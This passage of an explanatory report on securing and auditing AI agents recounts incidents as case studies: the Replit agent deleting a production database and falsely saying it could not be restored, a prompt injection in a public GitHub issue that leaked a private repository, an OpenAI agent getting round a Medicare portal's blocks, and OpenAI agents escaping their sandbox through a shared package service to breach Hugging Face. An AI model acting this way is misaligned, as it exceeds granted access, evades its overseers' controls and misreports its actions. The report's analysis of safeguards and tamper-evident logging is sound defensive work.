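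Lemkin reported the deletion on X, and Masad replied that the company had seen his post. The agent's account was unreliable. It told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent also said that nobody could restore the database, but Lemkin's posts, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, show that he later restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

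Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode in which the agent can't change code, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). NDTV reported that he also promised a postmortem.

Scope and approval both failed. If the agent's credential had worked only on the development database, the same command would presumably have destroyed only test data. Software could also have held the deletion until Lemkin approved it, but it is less certain that this would have saved the data, because the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

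### A private repository in a public comment

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Its Agentic Workflows feature lets a team describe a job in plain text for an agent to carry out. On 7 July 2026 the company Noma Security disclosed GitLost, a demonstration attack on this feature, which SiliconANGLE reported in *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

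The agent's task was to read issues (reports or requests that people post about a project) in a public repository and reply with a comment. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Answering an issue in a public repository normally requires access only to that repository. Noma's researchers put hidden instructions in a public issue, and the agent copied the contents of a private repository into a public comment.

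The attacker did not need an account with the organisation or a stolen password. The prompt injection worked because the agent had permission both to read the private code and to post the comment. The failures were in the scope of those permissions and in the flow of data from the code to the comment.

Reports disagreed about who was responsible. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blamed the workflow's configuration, which would make each customer responsible for narrowing its own permissions. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treated it as a flaw in GitHub's product. When The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* appeared, GitHub had not released a code fix or documented the problem.

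Limiting the agent to the public repository would presumably have prevented this leak, because the agent would have had no private code to post. A team that wants an agent to search private code could run that search in a separate workflow that can't comment in public. Confidentiality labels might also have blocked the comment, but only if they had stayed attached to the text as the model processed it.

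The demonstration shows that such a leak is possible under these settings, but not how many organisations use them or whether anyone has stolen code this way.

### Non-public files on a Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent had internet access and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. The sites it visited included a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

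Researchers use the portal to get aggregate figures, and the agent could have done the same. Instead, after the portal refused some of its requests, the agent exploited a flaw in the public interface to reach non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying the agent "found a way around those blocks".

OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, in an email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or credentials. The Australian government described the impact as minor.

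Neither organisation noticed at the time. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents that the government released in November:

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach after reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security reports |
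| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email |

Most other accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find it and another four to tell the agency. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that it might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

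OpenAI has since promised to notify affected organisations immediately, even before it has all the facts. Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and sounds an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Australian minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government platform.

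Mediation and detection failed. OpenAI had allowed the agent to use the internet, but Services Australia had never granted it access to the files. A list of approved websites would probably not have helped, because the portal held the kind of statistics the task called for. A gateway that allowed only ordinary searches and downloads could presumably have stopped the breach, but it would have had to recognise a harmful request without any information about the site. The portal was the better place for a reliable check, since its operator knew which files were public.

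### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof.

OpenAI ran the test on several models. The main ones in the incident were an internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the agents' network access was limited to installing software packages through an internal service. They weren't supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another.

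#### From shared notes to internet access

Many sandboxes used the same credential to reach the package service, which could itself connect to the internet. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, describes how agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the service in May. They used the credential OpenAI had given them and exploited no vulnerability, so the incident began as misuse of granted access. By 26 May, some agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service without permission.

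In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and set up a new message board later that day.

Agents then found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. They combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 production servers and gain full control of at least one machine. They also took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

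#### How the agents worked together

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

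Some agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped because its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first resumed, writing that "GO authorization" had arrived. No agent on the message board had authority to approve an attack on another company. Some agents refused to take part, but their refusals didn't restrict the others.

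OpenAI's technical report presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions online, while the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained them by the intended method. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. If the researchers are right, moving the answers somewhere safer would probably not have prevented the attack, though that is also an inference.

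Impossible tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. When the intended route failed, the agents kept looking for others, much as the agent in the Medicare case did.

The outside investigation is useful evidence because Wijk and colleagues saw over a thousand transcripts and wrote their findings without seeing OpenAI's technical report. But they depended on OpenAI for the data, spent six days on its premises and had to rely heavily on error-prone AI agents to read the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The investigators focused on 7–13 July, so their report doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings or of its own response.

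#### The missed warnings

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July about suspicious activity in its own systems. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the activity to the intrusion.

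OpenAI had detected parts of the problem weeks before the intrusion but hadn't passed on or acted on what it knew. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't realise how significant the message board was.

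Access control failed in several places. Identity failed because the shared credential couldn't show which agent had made a request. The credential's scope was too broad, letting agents write notes when they only needed to install packages. The most serious failure was in mediation, because the package service gave the agents a way around the network controls. The "GO" message shows that there was no approval step, and the unheeded warnings were a failure of detection and response.

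### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began containing the incident in July by stopping the tests, removing the package service from the research environment and cutting network access. On 18 August it announced wider changes in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

- **Isolation:** Programs that run code written by a model need stronger sandboxes.
- **Network access:** Higher-risk workloads have more barriers between them and the internet. OpenAI designed these so that an attacker who takes over one workload or supporting service can't get out through it alone.
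- **Permissions:** OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, the access that accounts hold even when they aren't using it.
- **Monitoring:** Automated monitors must watch all reinforcement-learning training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the activity.

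Many research workloads were still paused at that point because they didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered. OpenAI didn't list the permissions it had removed, so outsiders can't tell how much narrower its agents' access has become.

The intrusion was only one reason for these changes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI telling reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company was also preparing a model called Astra, which it thought might have critical cyber capabilities.

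According to the technical report of 26 August, high-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, though some can use a controlled store of saved web content. OpenAI is also building controls to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits.

OpenAI infers that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The comparison probably favours the monitor, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and in June they let the run continue.

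In a separate test after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That may still not be enough for a test with thousands of agents. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into seven, and one agent was enough to start the main message board.

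OpenAI found more incidents as it reviewed its records, and by October it had notified over 100 organisations of incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. The review now covers agent tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon also told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, compared with 12 weeks in the Medicare case. If the hack happened shortly before the hearing, as KBC's account suggests, the new controls had improved detection but hadn't contained every agent.

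### Misused access and ungranted access

| Case | Access the agent used | Links that failed | Who discovered it | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Granted | Scope, approval | The user | Separate development and production databases |
| GitHub demonstration | Granted | Scope, data flow | Outside researchers | No code fix when first reported |
| Medicare | Never granted by the portal's operator | Mediation, detection | OpenAI, about eight weeks later | Real-time monitoring and faster notification |
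| Hugging Face | Granted at first, then ungranted | Identity, scope, mediation, approval, detection | Hugging Face | Stronger isolation, fewer shared services and privileges |

The Replit and GitHub cases have fairly simple remedies. Neither agent needed the access that caused the damage, so an administrator could have removed it without stopping the agent from doing its job. This would presumably have worked however the model behaved, because the permission check would have blocked the deletion or the reading of private data.

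The Hugging Face case gives some direct evidence that restricting one credential is not enough while agents can still reach a vulnerable service with its own internet connection. OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July and blocked the routes it knew about, but within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had found another route through the package service and were back on the internet.

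Narrow permissions limited what one agent could do in the attack. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained a temporary credential for one of Hugging Face's servers. The credential let it read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. This did not stop the attack, because other agents got further with different credentials and flaws.

Key-bound tokens, such as those in DPoP, might also have helped, because the Hugging Face credentials that agents found online worked for anyone who had a copy. This too is an inference, and the agents might still have created their own accounts and looked for flaws from there.

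The agents got past strict limits by exploiting vulnerabilities and using credentials they found, a risk NIST warned about in its August post. An organisation therefore has to check what an agent can reach itself and what each service can reach on the agent's behalf.

At Maya's company, a network rule allows only the gateway to contact the payment system. Suppose the refund agent can also send error reports to a logging server, and a later software update gives that server its own connection to the payment system. The agent may now have a route around the gateway, even though nobody has changed its permissions. To find such routes, the company could try to reach the payment system from the agent's sandbox through every service the agent can use, and repeat the test whenever one of those services changes.

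## What does the enforcement point record, and can the record be trusted?

OpenAI found the Medicare breach about eight weeks after it happened, by going through old agent runs. Reconstructing what an agent did depends on what software recorded at the time, and on nobody having changed that record since. At Maya's company, the gateway is a good place to keep the record because it handles each call before the payment system does, and the agent can't edit the gateway's log.

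### The record of the £40 refund

The gateway writes a decision record for every tool call, whether or not it allows the call. The one for order 4417 might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Request 14:02:10, result 14:02:11 | Whether the grant and Maya's rights were still valid |
| User | Maya | Whose limits applied |
| Agent and version | Refund agent 3.2 | Whether the agent had changed since the company tested it |
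| Task grant | One £40 refund on order 4417, to the original card, by 14:12; use 1 of 1 | What the task allowed, and whether the agent had already used the grant |
| Request | Issue refund; order 4417; £40.00; card ID 7Q2 | Exactly what the gateway checked |
| Sources of values | Order number from Maya; amount and card from the order database | Whether an outsider supplied any of the values |
| Policy | Refund policy, version 12 | Which rules applied |
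| Decision | Permitted; receipt address removed | What the gateway did, and how it changed the call |
| Approval | Not required up to £50 | Whether a person had to consent, and who did |
| Result | Paid, reference R-5520 | Whether money moved, and where to find it in the payment system's log |

The agent's version number is useful only if the company can look up what it referred to. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a ledger that covers model selection, fine-tuning, evaluation, deployment and incidents. The company also has to keep old versions of its policies. With version 12 of the policy and the recorded facts, an investigator can rerun the decision and check the gateway's answer, much as PACE's verifier recomputes decisions from stored evidence.

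The gateway should write most of the record before it sends the request, then add the result in a second entry. If it waited for the result before writing anything, a crash could leave a payment with no record.

Logs often lack some of these fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program had to flag risky kinds of action in general, and it flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. The IETF's working draft on agent identity sets seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that these fields include the requested action but not the values that determine its effect. A log could therefore meet this minimum by recording that the agent issued a refund, without the amount or the card.

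### The agent's own transcript

The harness usually keeps a record too, a transcript of the user's messages, the model's text, the tool calls and their results. The gateway may never receive the conversation that led to the refund. The transcript includes that conversation, but it comes from the system under investigation.

The model's statements may be false, as when Replit's agent told its user that nobody could restore the deleted database. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a fix in which the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call and compares the receipts with what the model claims. This comparison catches the error if the model reports five results and the receipt lists three, and it can also catch a call that the model invented or left out.

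Receipts don't help if the software that writes them is faulty. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the transcripts of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked calls the model had made and gave no indication that anything was missing.

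Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Language models made this judgment by reading the source code, and the human check didn't cover this question, so the count is less certain than if people had confirmed it.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for an independent record. The team altered 115 transcripts in one place each, for instance by changing a failed test to a passed one, and asked readers whether someone had tampered with them:

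| Reader | Altered transcripts flagged | Unaltered transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by also flagging two in five genuine transcripts as altered. The models were much better at explaining what had happened. With the transcript, they correctly named the fault the coding agent was dealing with in 74–91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the finished code. A transcript is therefore a good source of explanations, but an investigator has to check them against something the harness didn't write.

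### A hash chain over three records

The gateway's log also needs protection, because someone could edit it later. The usual method is a hash chain. H is a hash function, as in SUDP, and r(i) is record number i:

`h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))`

Each record's hash depends on the record and on the previous hash. The first one uses a fixed starting value, h(0). Suppose the log has three records, and an employee who has stolen £360 changes the second from £40 to £400 to cover the gap. An auditor recomputes the chain from the start. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones:

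| Record | Hash stored in the log | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads order 4417 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2. Refund of £40, changed to £400 | 92c7 | 7d18 |
| 3. Agent reads order 4502 | e05b | b6e4 |

The check fails at record 2, where 7d18 doesn't match 92c7. It also fails at record 3, which nobody changed, because that record's hash depends on record 2's hash.

A more careful thief would replace the stored hashes with 7d18 and b6e4, and then every check would pass. Deleting record 3 is even easier, because the first two records form a valid chain and nothing in them shows that a third existed.

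If the gateway signs each hash with a private key, the log is harder to rewrite, because someone who can edit it but doesn't have the key can't sign the new hashes. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that chains its decision records and also uses a secret key to issue receipts for users' messages. Anyone who can check such a receipt has the key and could forge another, so an outside auditor would need receipts signed with a private key and checked with the matching public key.

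Signatures don't reveal that someone has deleted the latest records, because the earlier ones are still correctly signed. Whoever controls the gateway and its key can also rewrite the log and sign it again. To help detect both, the gateway could regularly send a checkpoint to someone outside the company, for example every hour. The checkpoint would contain the number of records and the latest hash, here "3, e05b". A shortened log would then have too few records, and a rewritten one would have the wrong hash.

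| Change to the log | Chain alone | Chain with signatures | Chain with outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record but leave the hashes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Delete the latest records | Missed | Missed | Detected if a checkpoint covers them |
| Rewrite the log without the signing key | Missed | Detected | Detected up to the last checkpoint |
| Rewrite the log with the signing key | Missed | Missed | Detected up to the last checkpoint |
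| Never write the record | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Kodathala suggests storing checkpoints in a public log or on a medium that doesn't allow changes. Some designs use a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) does so because when a company keeps its own append-only log, everyone else still has to trust the company. Only the hashes go on the blockchain, not the sensitive records. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder can also publish its checkpoints on a public ledger. In tests with artificial data, it detected edits, deletions and reordering. For Maya's company, emailing the hashes to an auditor would probably work just as well, as long as the auditor kept them safe.

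None of this protects against a record that was false or missing from the start. Dai and colleagues gave a coding harness a hash chain over its own transcript. The chain verified in all 28 runs, even though they had made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 of them and, in the other 14, add a sentence the model never wrote.

### Calls that never reached the gateway

The gateway can't record a call that doesn't pass through it. Kodathala connected two agent harnesses to aiAuthZ but left their built-in file, command and web tools switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway, so the gateway's log would have contained no sign of the action.

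To find such calls, the company has to compare the gateway's log with records that other systems keep. The authorisation server records each token it issues, and the payment system records each refund it makes. One afternoon's records might look like this:

| Authorisation server | Gateway | Payment system | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for £40, order 4417 | Permitted | £40 paid | The records agree |
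| Token for £30, order 4502 | No record | No payment | The agent never used the token |
| Token for £180, order 4630 | Permitted | No payment | The request failed or is still in a queue |
| No token | No record | £400 paid on order 5120 | Someone made the payment without using the gateway |

The last row is the most serious. The company can find every case like it by taking the refunds in the payment system's log and removing those that also appear in the gateway's:

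`refunds outside the gateway = payment system's refunds − gateway's refunds`

The two logs need a shared identifier for each refund. The identifier that the gateway sends so that the payment system can recognise repeats would work. The comparison will also include refunds that Maya made by hand, so the payment system must record which credential was used for each payment, and Maya and the agent must have separate credentials. Different people should control the two logs, because an administrator with access to both could edit them to match.

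Zhao works through a similar comparison with invented records. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows this to the checkable claim that every email with an attachment sent outside the firm in March was covered by a grant a person had approved beforehand. To check it, an auditor compares the logs of the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway.

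- For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment.
- For another, the user had clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the authorisation server had issued no grant. This one email disproves the claim, provided the server's log is complete.
- For a third, the company had lost the server's log for that hour. The auditor can't decide whether anyone approved it.
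- The mail gateway delivered four emails and the agent's signed log lists three. People could use the same email account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can never establish such a claim. Suppose that in one month the agent sent two emails, both with approval, and that in another it also sent a third without approval and left it out of its log. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who read only the log would have to reach the same verdict on both, and "the claim is true" would be wrong for one of them. Signing the log would not help, because the missing email was never in it. The proof assumes that independent systems keep accurate records, which a company would have to check separately.

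Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on real agent runs. A program outside the harness logged every exchange with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Other software compared this log with the harness's transcript in both directions. The team settled the comparison rules before collecting the last set of transcripts. On that set, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered transcripts. It also found genuine gaps in 15 of the unaltered transcripts, all from SWE-agent.

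The comparison did less well on an earlier set of transcripts, catching 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagging 37 of the 115 unaltered transcripts. The false alarms fell to one after the researchers exempted more kinds of harmless difference. A company that set this up for its own harness would probably need to make similar adjustments. The tests covered only five coding harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes.

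In the hardest test, the harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before the model or the transcript received it. The log of exchanges with the model therefore recorded the false pass. The log of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because the operating system had reported the failure separately. Maya's company can use the payment system's log for the same kind of check. If a faulty refund tool pays £400 but reports £40 to the gateway, the gateway's log will be wrong, and only the payment system's log will show the £400.

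Some actions leave no second record to compare with the log, as would happen if the agent sent customers' addresses to an outside website by a route that nobody monitored. Blocking routes around the enforcement point, as the company does for the payment system, therefore also makes the log more complete.

### What happens between tool calls

Even a complete log of tool calls can miss the cause of a bad call. Suppose a customer writes in a ticket that all future refunds should go to a new card. The harness saves this in the agent's long-term memory without recording that a customer wrote it. A week later, in another conversation, the agent reads the memory and proposes a refund to that card. The gateway records the source of the card number only as "memory", so an investigator can't trace it back to the customer.

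This kind of loss seems to be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model, 48 of which kept a claim but lost the limits that came with its source. They propose that the harness write a record whenever information moves, such as when a web page enters the model's input or when the harness shortens a conversation or saves something to memory. Each record lists the input, the output, where the information came from and the trust level the system assigns to it. An investigator could use these records to trace the card number from the refund back to the memory and then to the ticket.

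They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained one of six kinds of deliberate fault. The last column is the share of faulty runs in which the records identified the step where the problem began:

| What the log covered | Faults detected | False alarms | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard monitoring events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
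| Movements of information, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| The same, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The gap results partly from the test's design. Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that occur when information moves, which is what their records cover. The log of tool calls detected faults in 20 of the 120 faulty runs (16.7%). Each kind of fault had 20 runs, so the log may have detected one kind and missed the other five. The test shows that a log of tool calls can't reveal these faults, but it doesn't measure how often they cause trouble in practice.

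Removing the links between inputs and outputs from the records cut the share of correctly identified steps from 98.3% to 48.3%, a bigger drop than removing any other part caused. Those links also add little overhead. A record averaged 524 bytes and typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write. Checks that need a model have much higher overhead.

The harness writes these records, so they have the same weakness as its transcript. Shah and Kathrotia assume that nobody has compromised the harness. The records would help Maya's company explain a bad refund, but the gateway's and payment system's logs would be better evidence that the refund happened.

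Wang and colleagues define the execution provenance of a run as a graph of the material an agent used, the steps it took and the relations between them. They found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to action, and few systems that reported protecting their records from tampering. Their survey covers only works they found by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed some.

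### A clean log after an attack

A confused-deputy attack can leave a log full of valid entries, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example. The attacker who added a new card number to the ticket for order 4417 could leave a similar log. If the company's policy accepted any valid card, the gateway would accurately record that the refund agent, acting for Maya, issued a permitted refund of £40 under the current policy.

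The record reveals the attack because it lists the ticket, not the order database, as the source of the card number. Without that field, it would look the same as the record of an honest refund. Even with the field, an investigator needs a reason to look and has to know that card numbers shouldn't come from tickets. The company could search every night for refunds whose card number came from a ticket, or for a single card that received refunds on several customers' orders.

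If a customer gets a refund with a false story about a broken kettle, no field in the record looks wrong. The evidence of fraud is the kettle or the customer's history of similar claims.

### Refusals as warnings

Refused calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds. The Medicare portal refused some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way around it, and Hugging Face's systems denied one agent's requests for wider access during the July intrusion. A sudden run of refusals is worth a person's attention when the agent's calls are rarely refused.

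The gateway should record the reason for each refusal, even if it doesn't return that reason to the agent. When aiAuthZ refuses a call because of a forbidden file path, for example, it stores a short code for the reason and the path itself. If the refund agent tries to pay £400 to an unfamiliar account, the record will contain the account number, and the company can check whether any successful refund went there. A harness that discards rejected calls, as SWE-agent did, would lose this information.

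Some refused calls are legitimate. In Kodathala's tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, aiAuthZ blocked seven calls that the attacker wanted, including two password changes, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. An attacker could provoke harmless refusals to hide a serious one, so the company should sort refusals by what the agent tried to do as well as count them.

### The cost to privacy

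A detailed log is also a collection of sensitive data. The gateway removed the customer's billing address and fraud score before returning the payment system's reply to the agent. If it then saved the full reply in its log, anyone with access to the log could read both. The log also records everything Maya asks the agent to do, so her employer could use it to monitor her work.

The company can store an identifier for the card instead of its number, and keep longer text in a separate encrypted store with fewer readers. A plain hash doesn't hide a short value such as a postcode, because someone could hash every postcode and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without the key. Screenshots are harder to protect, because an agent that works by looking at a screen may produce gigabytes of them, and an investigator needs the images themselves.

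Deleting personal data can conflict with a hash chain, since removing a record breaks the chain. aiAuthZ calculates its chain from the decision and a hash of the content, and stores the content separately in encrypted form. To delete the content, the gateway erases the encrypted data and keeps the record, so the chain still verifies. An investigator could later confirm that the gateway permitted a refund, but couldn't recover the erased details. The record still shows who made the request and when, which may also be personal data.

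### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. They also include AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery. A shop's refund agent is probably in neither group, but an agent that assesses customers' credit could be in the first.

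| Article | Who it applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into use | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs that are under their control |
| 26(6) | Deployers, who use a system in their work | Keep the automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months |

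The 2024 text of Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for providers. Both articles allow a different period where other laws, particularly data-protection law, require it.

Companies with Annex III systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and those with Annex I products have until 2 August 2028. *Article 113*, which sets the Act's start dates, originally had the Annex III duties begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them.

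artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide, presents these four items as the minimum for every high-risk system, though the Act doesn't require this.

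Zhao notes that Article 12 also doesn't specify who should write the logs, so a provider could probably meet it with a log that the harness keeps about itself. The legal minimum of six months may also be too short for a serious investigation. OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour goes back to November 2025, almost a year before the Australian hearing, and it couldn't have gone back that far if the company had deleted its logs after six months.

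## How far does this evidence support a claim that an agent is safe to run?

Before Maya's company lets the refund agent handle real money, someone has to decide whether the agent's policies, tests and logs together justify doing so. Other industries make this kind of decision with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting.

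A safety case consists of the objectives a system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the case shows otherwise. A case that relies on a completed checklist must also explain why completing the checklist makes the system safe.

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents raised doubts about relying on fixed design rules. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to advanced AI and set out several kinds of argument, including that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe and that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one. The refund agent can issue refunds, so its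 safety case has to rely on the controls around it.

### A safety case for the refund agent

The top claim is that the refund agent causes no refund outside its grant. A refund is outside the grant if it is for the wrong order or amount, goes to the wrong card, repeats an earlier refund, or is made after the grant has expired.

The case covers version 3.2 of the agent, version 12 of the refund policy, the current gateway and payment system, and requests from support staff. It doesn't cover leaks of customer data or whether customers deserved their refunds.

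| Supporting claim | Main evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway identifies the agent and the user correctly | Conformance tests with expired, missing and swapped credentials | A call that gets someone else's limits |
| The policy states the intended limits | Policy analysis, and review by someone who didn't write the policy | A permitted refund that the finance manager would never have allowed |
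| Every path to a refund goes through the gateway | A path inventory, and attempts to get round the gateway | Another route or credential that works |
| The payment system does only what the gateway permits | Conformance tests and adversarial tests | A refused call that moves money |
| The records are complete | Comparison of the gateway's log with the payment system's | A refund missing from the gateway's log |

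A conformance test checks whether software does what its specification requires. A path inventory lists every service the agent can reach and every credential that can move money.

Suppose the agent caused a refund outside its grant. If every path goes through the gateway, this refund did too. The gateway must then have applied the wrong person's limits, used a policy that allowed too much, or permitted one refund while the payment system made another. The claims about identity, policy and enforcement rule these out. Complete records don't prevent a bad refund, but without them the company might never learn of one.

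The top claim depends on all four claims about identity, policy, paths and enforcement, so doubts about them add up. If a reviewer thinks each has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 8%.

It's easy to attach evidence to a claim without an argument connecting them. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published outline of a safety case for advanced AI, which gave evidence but no argument for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks. Maya's company would make the same mistake if it supported "every path goes through the gateway" with a report of 500 blocked attacks but didn't explain why those attacks covered every path.

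The company also can't rely entirely on someone else's tests. Millstone and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence about the OBPE gateway: what they proved about the design, what conformance tests established about the code, what the benchmark showed, and what they know only from running a private production version. Their evaluation left out policies that depend on running totals or the order of events, and approvals that the gateway must store while a person decides. The refund agent needs a single-use limit, a cap on the total refunded per order, and the finance manager's approval for large refunds, so a company that installed OBPE would have to test all three itself.

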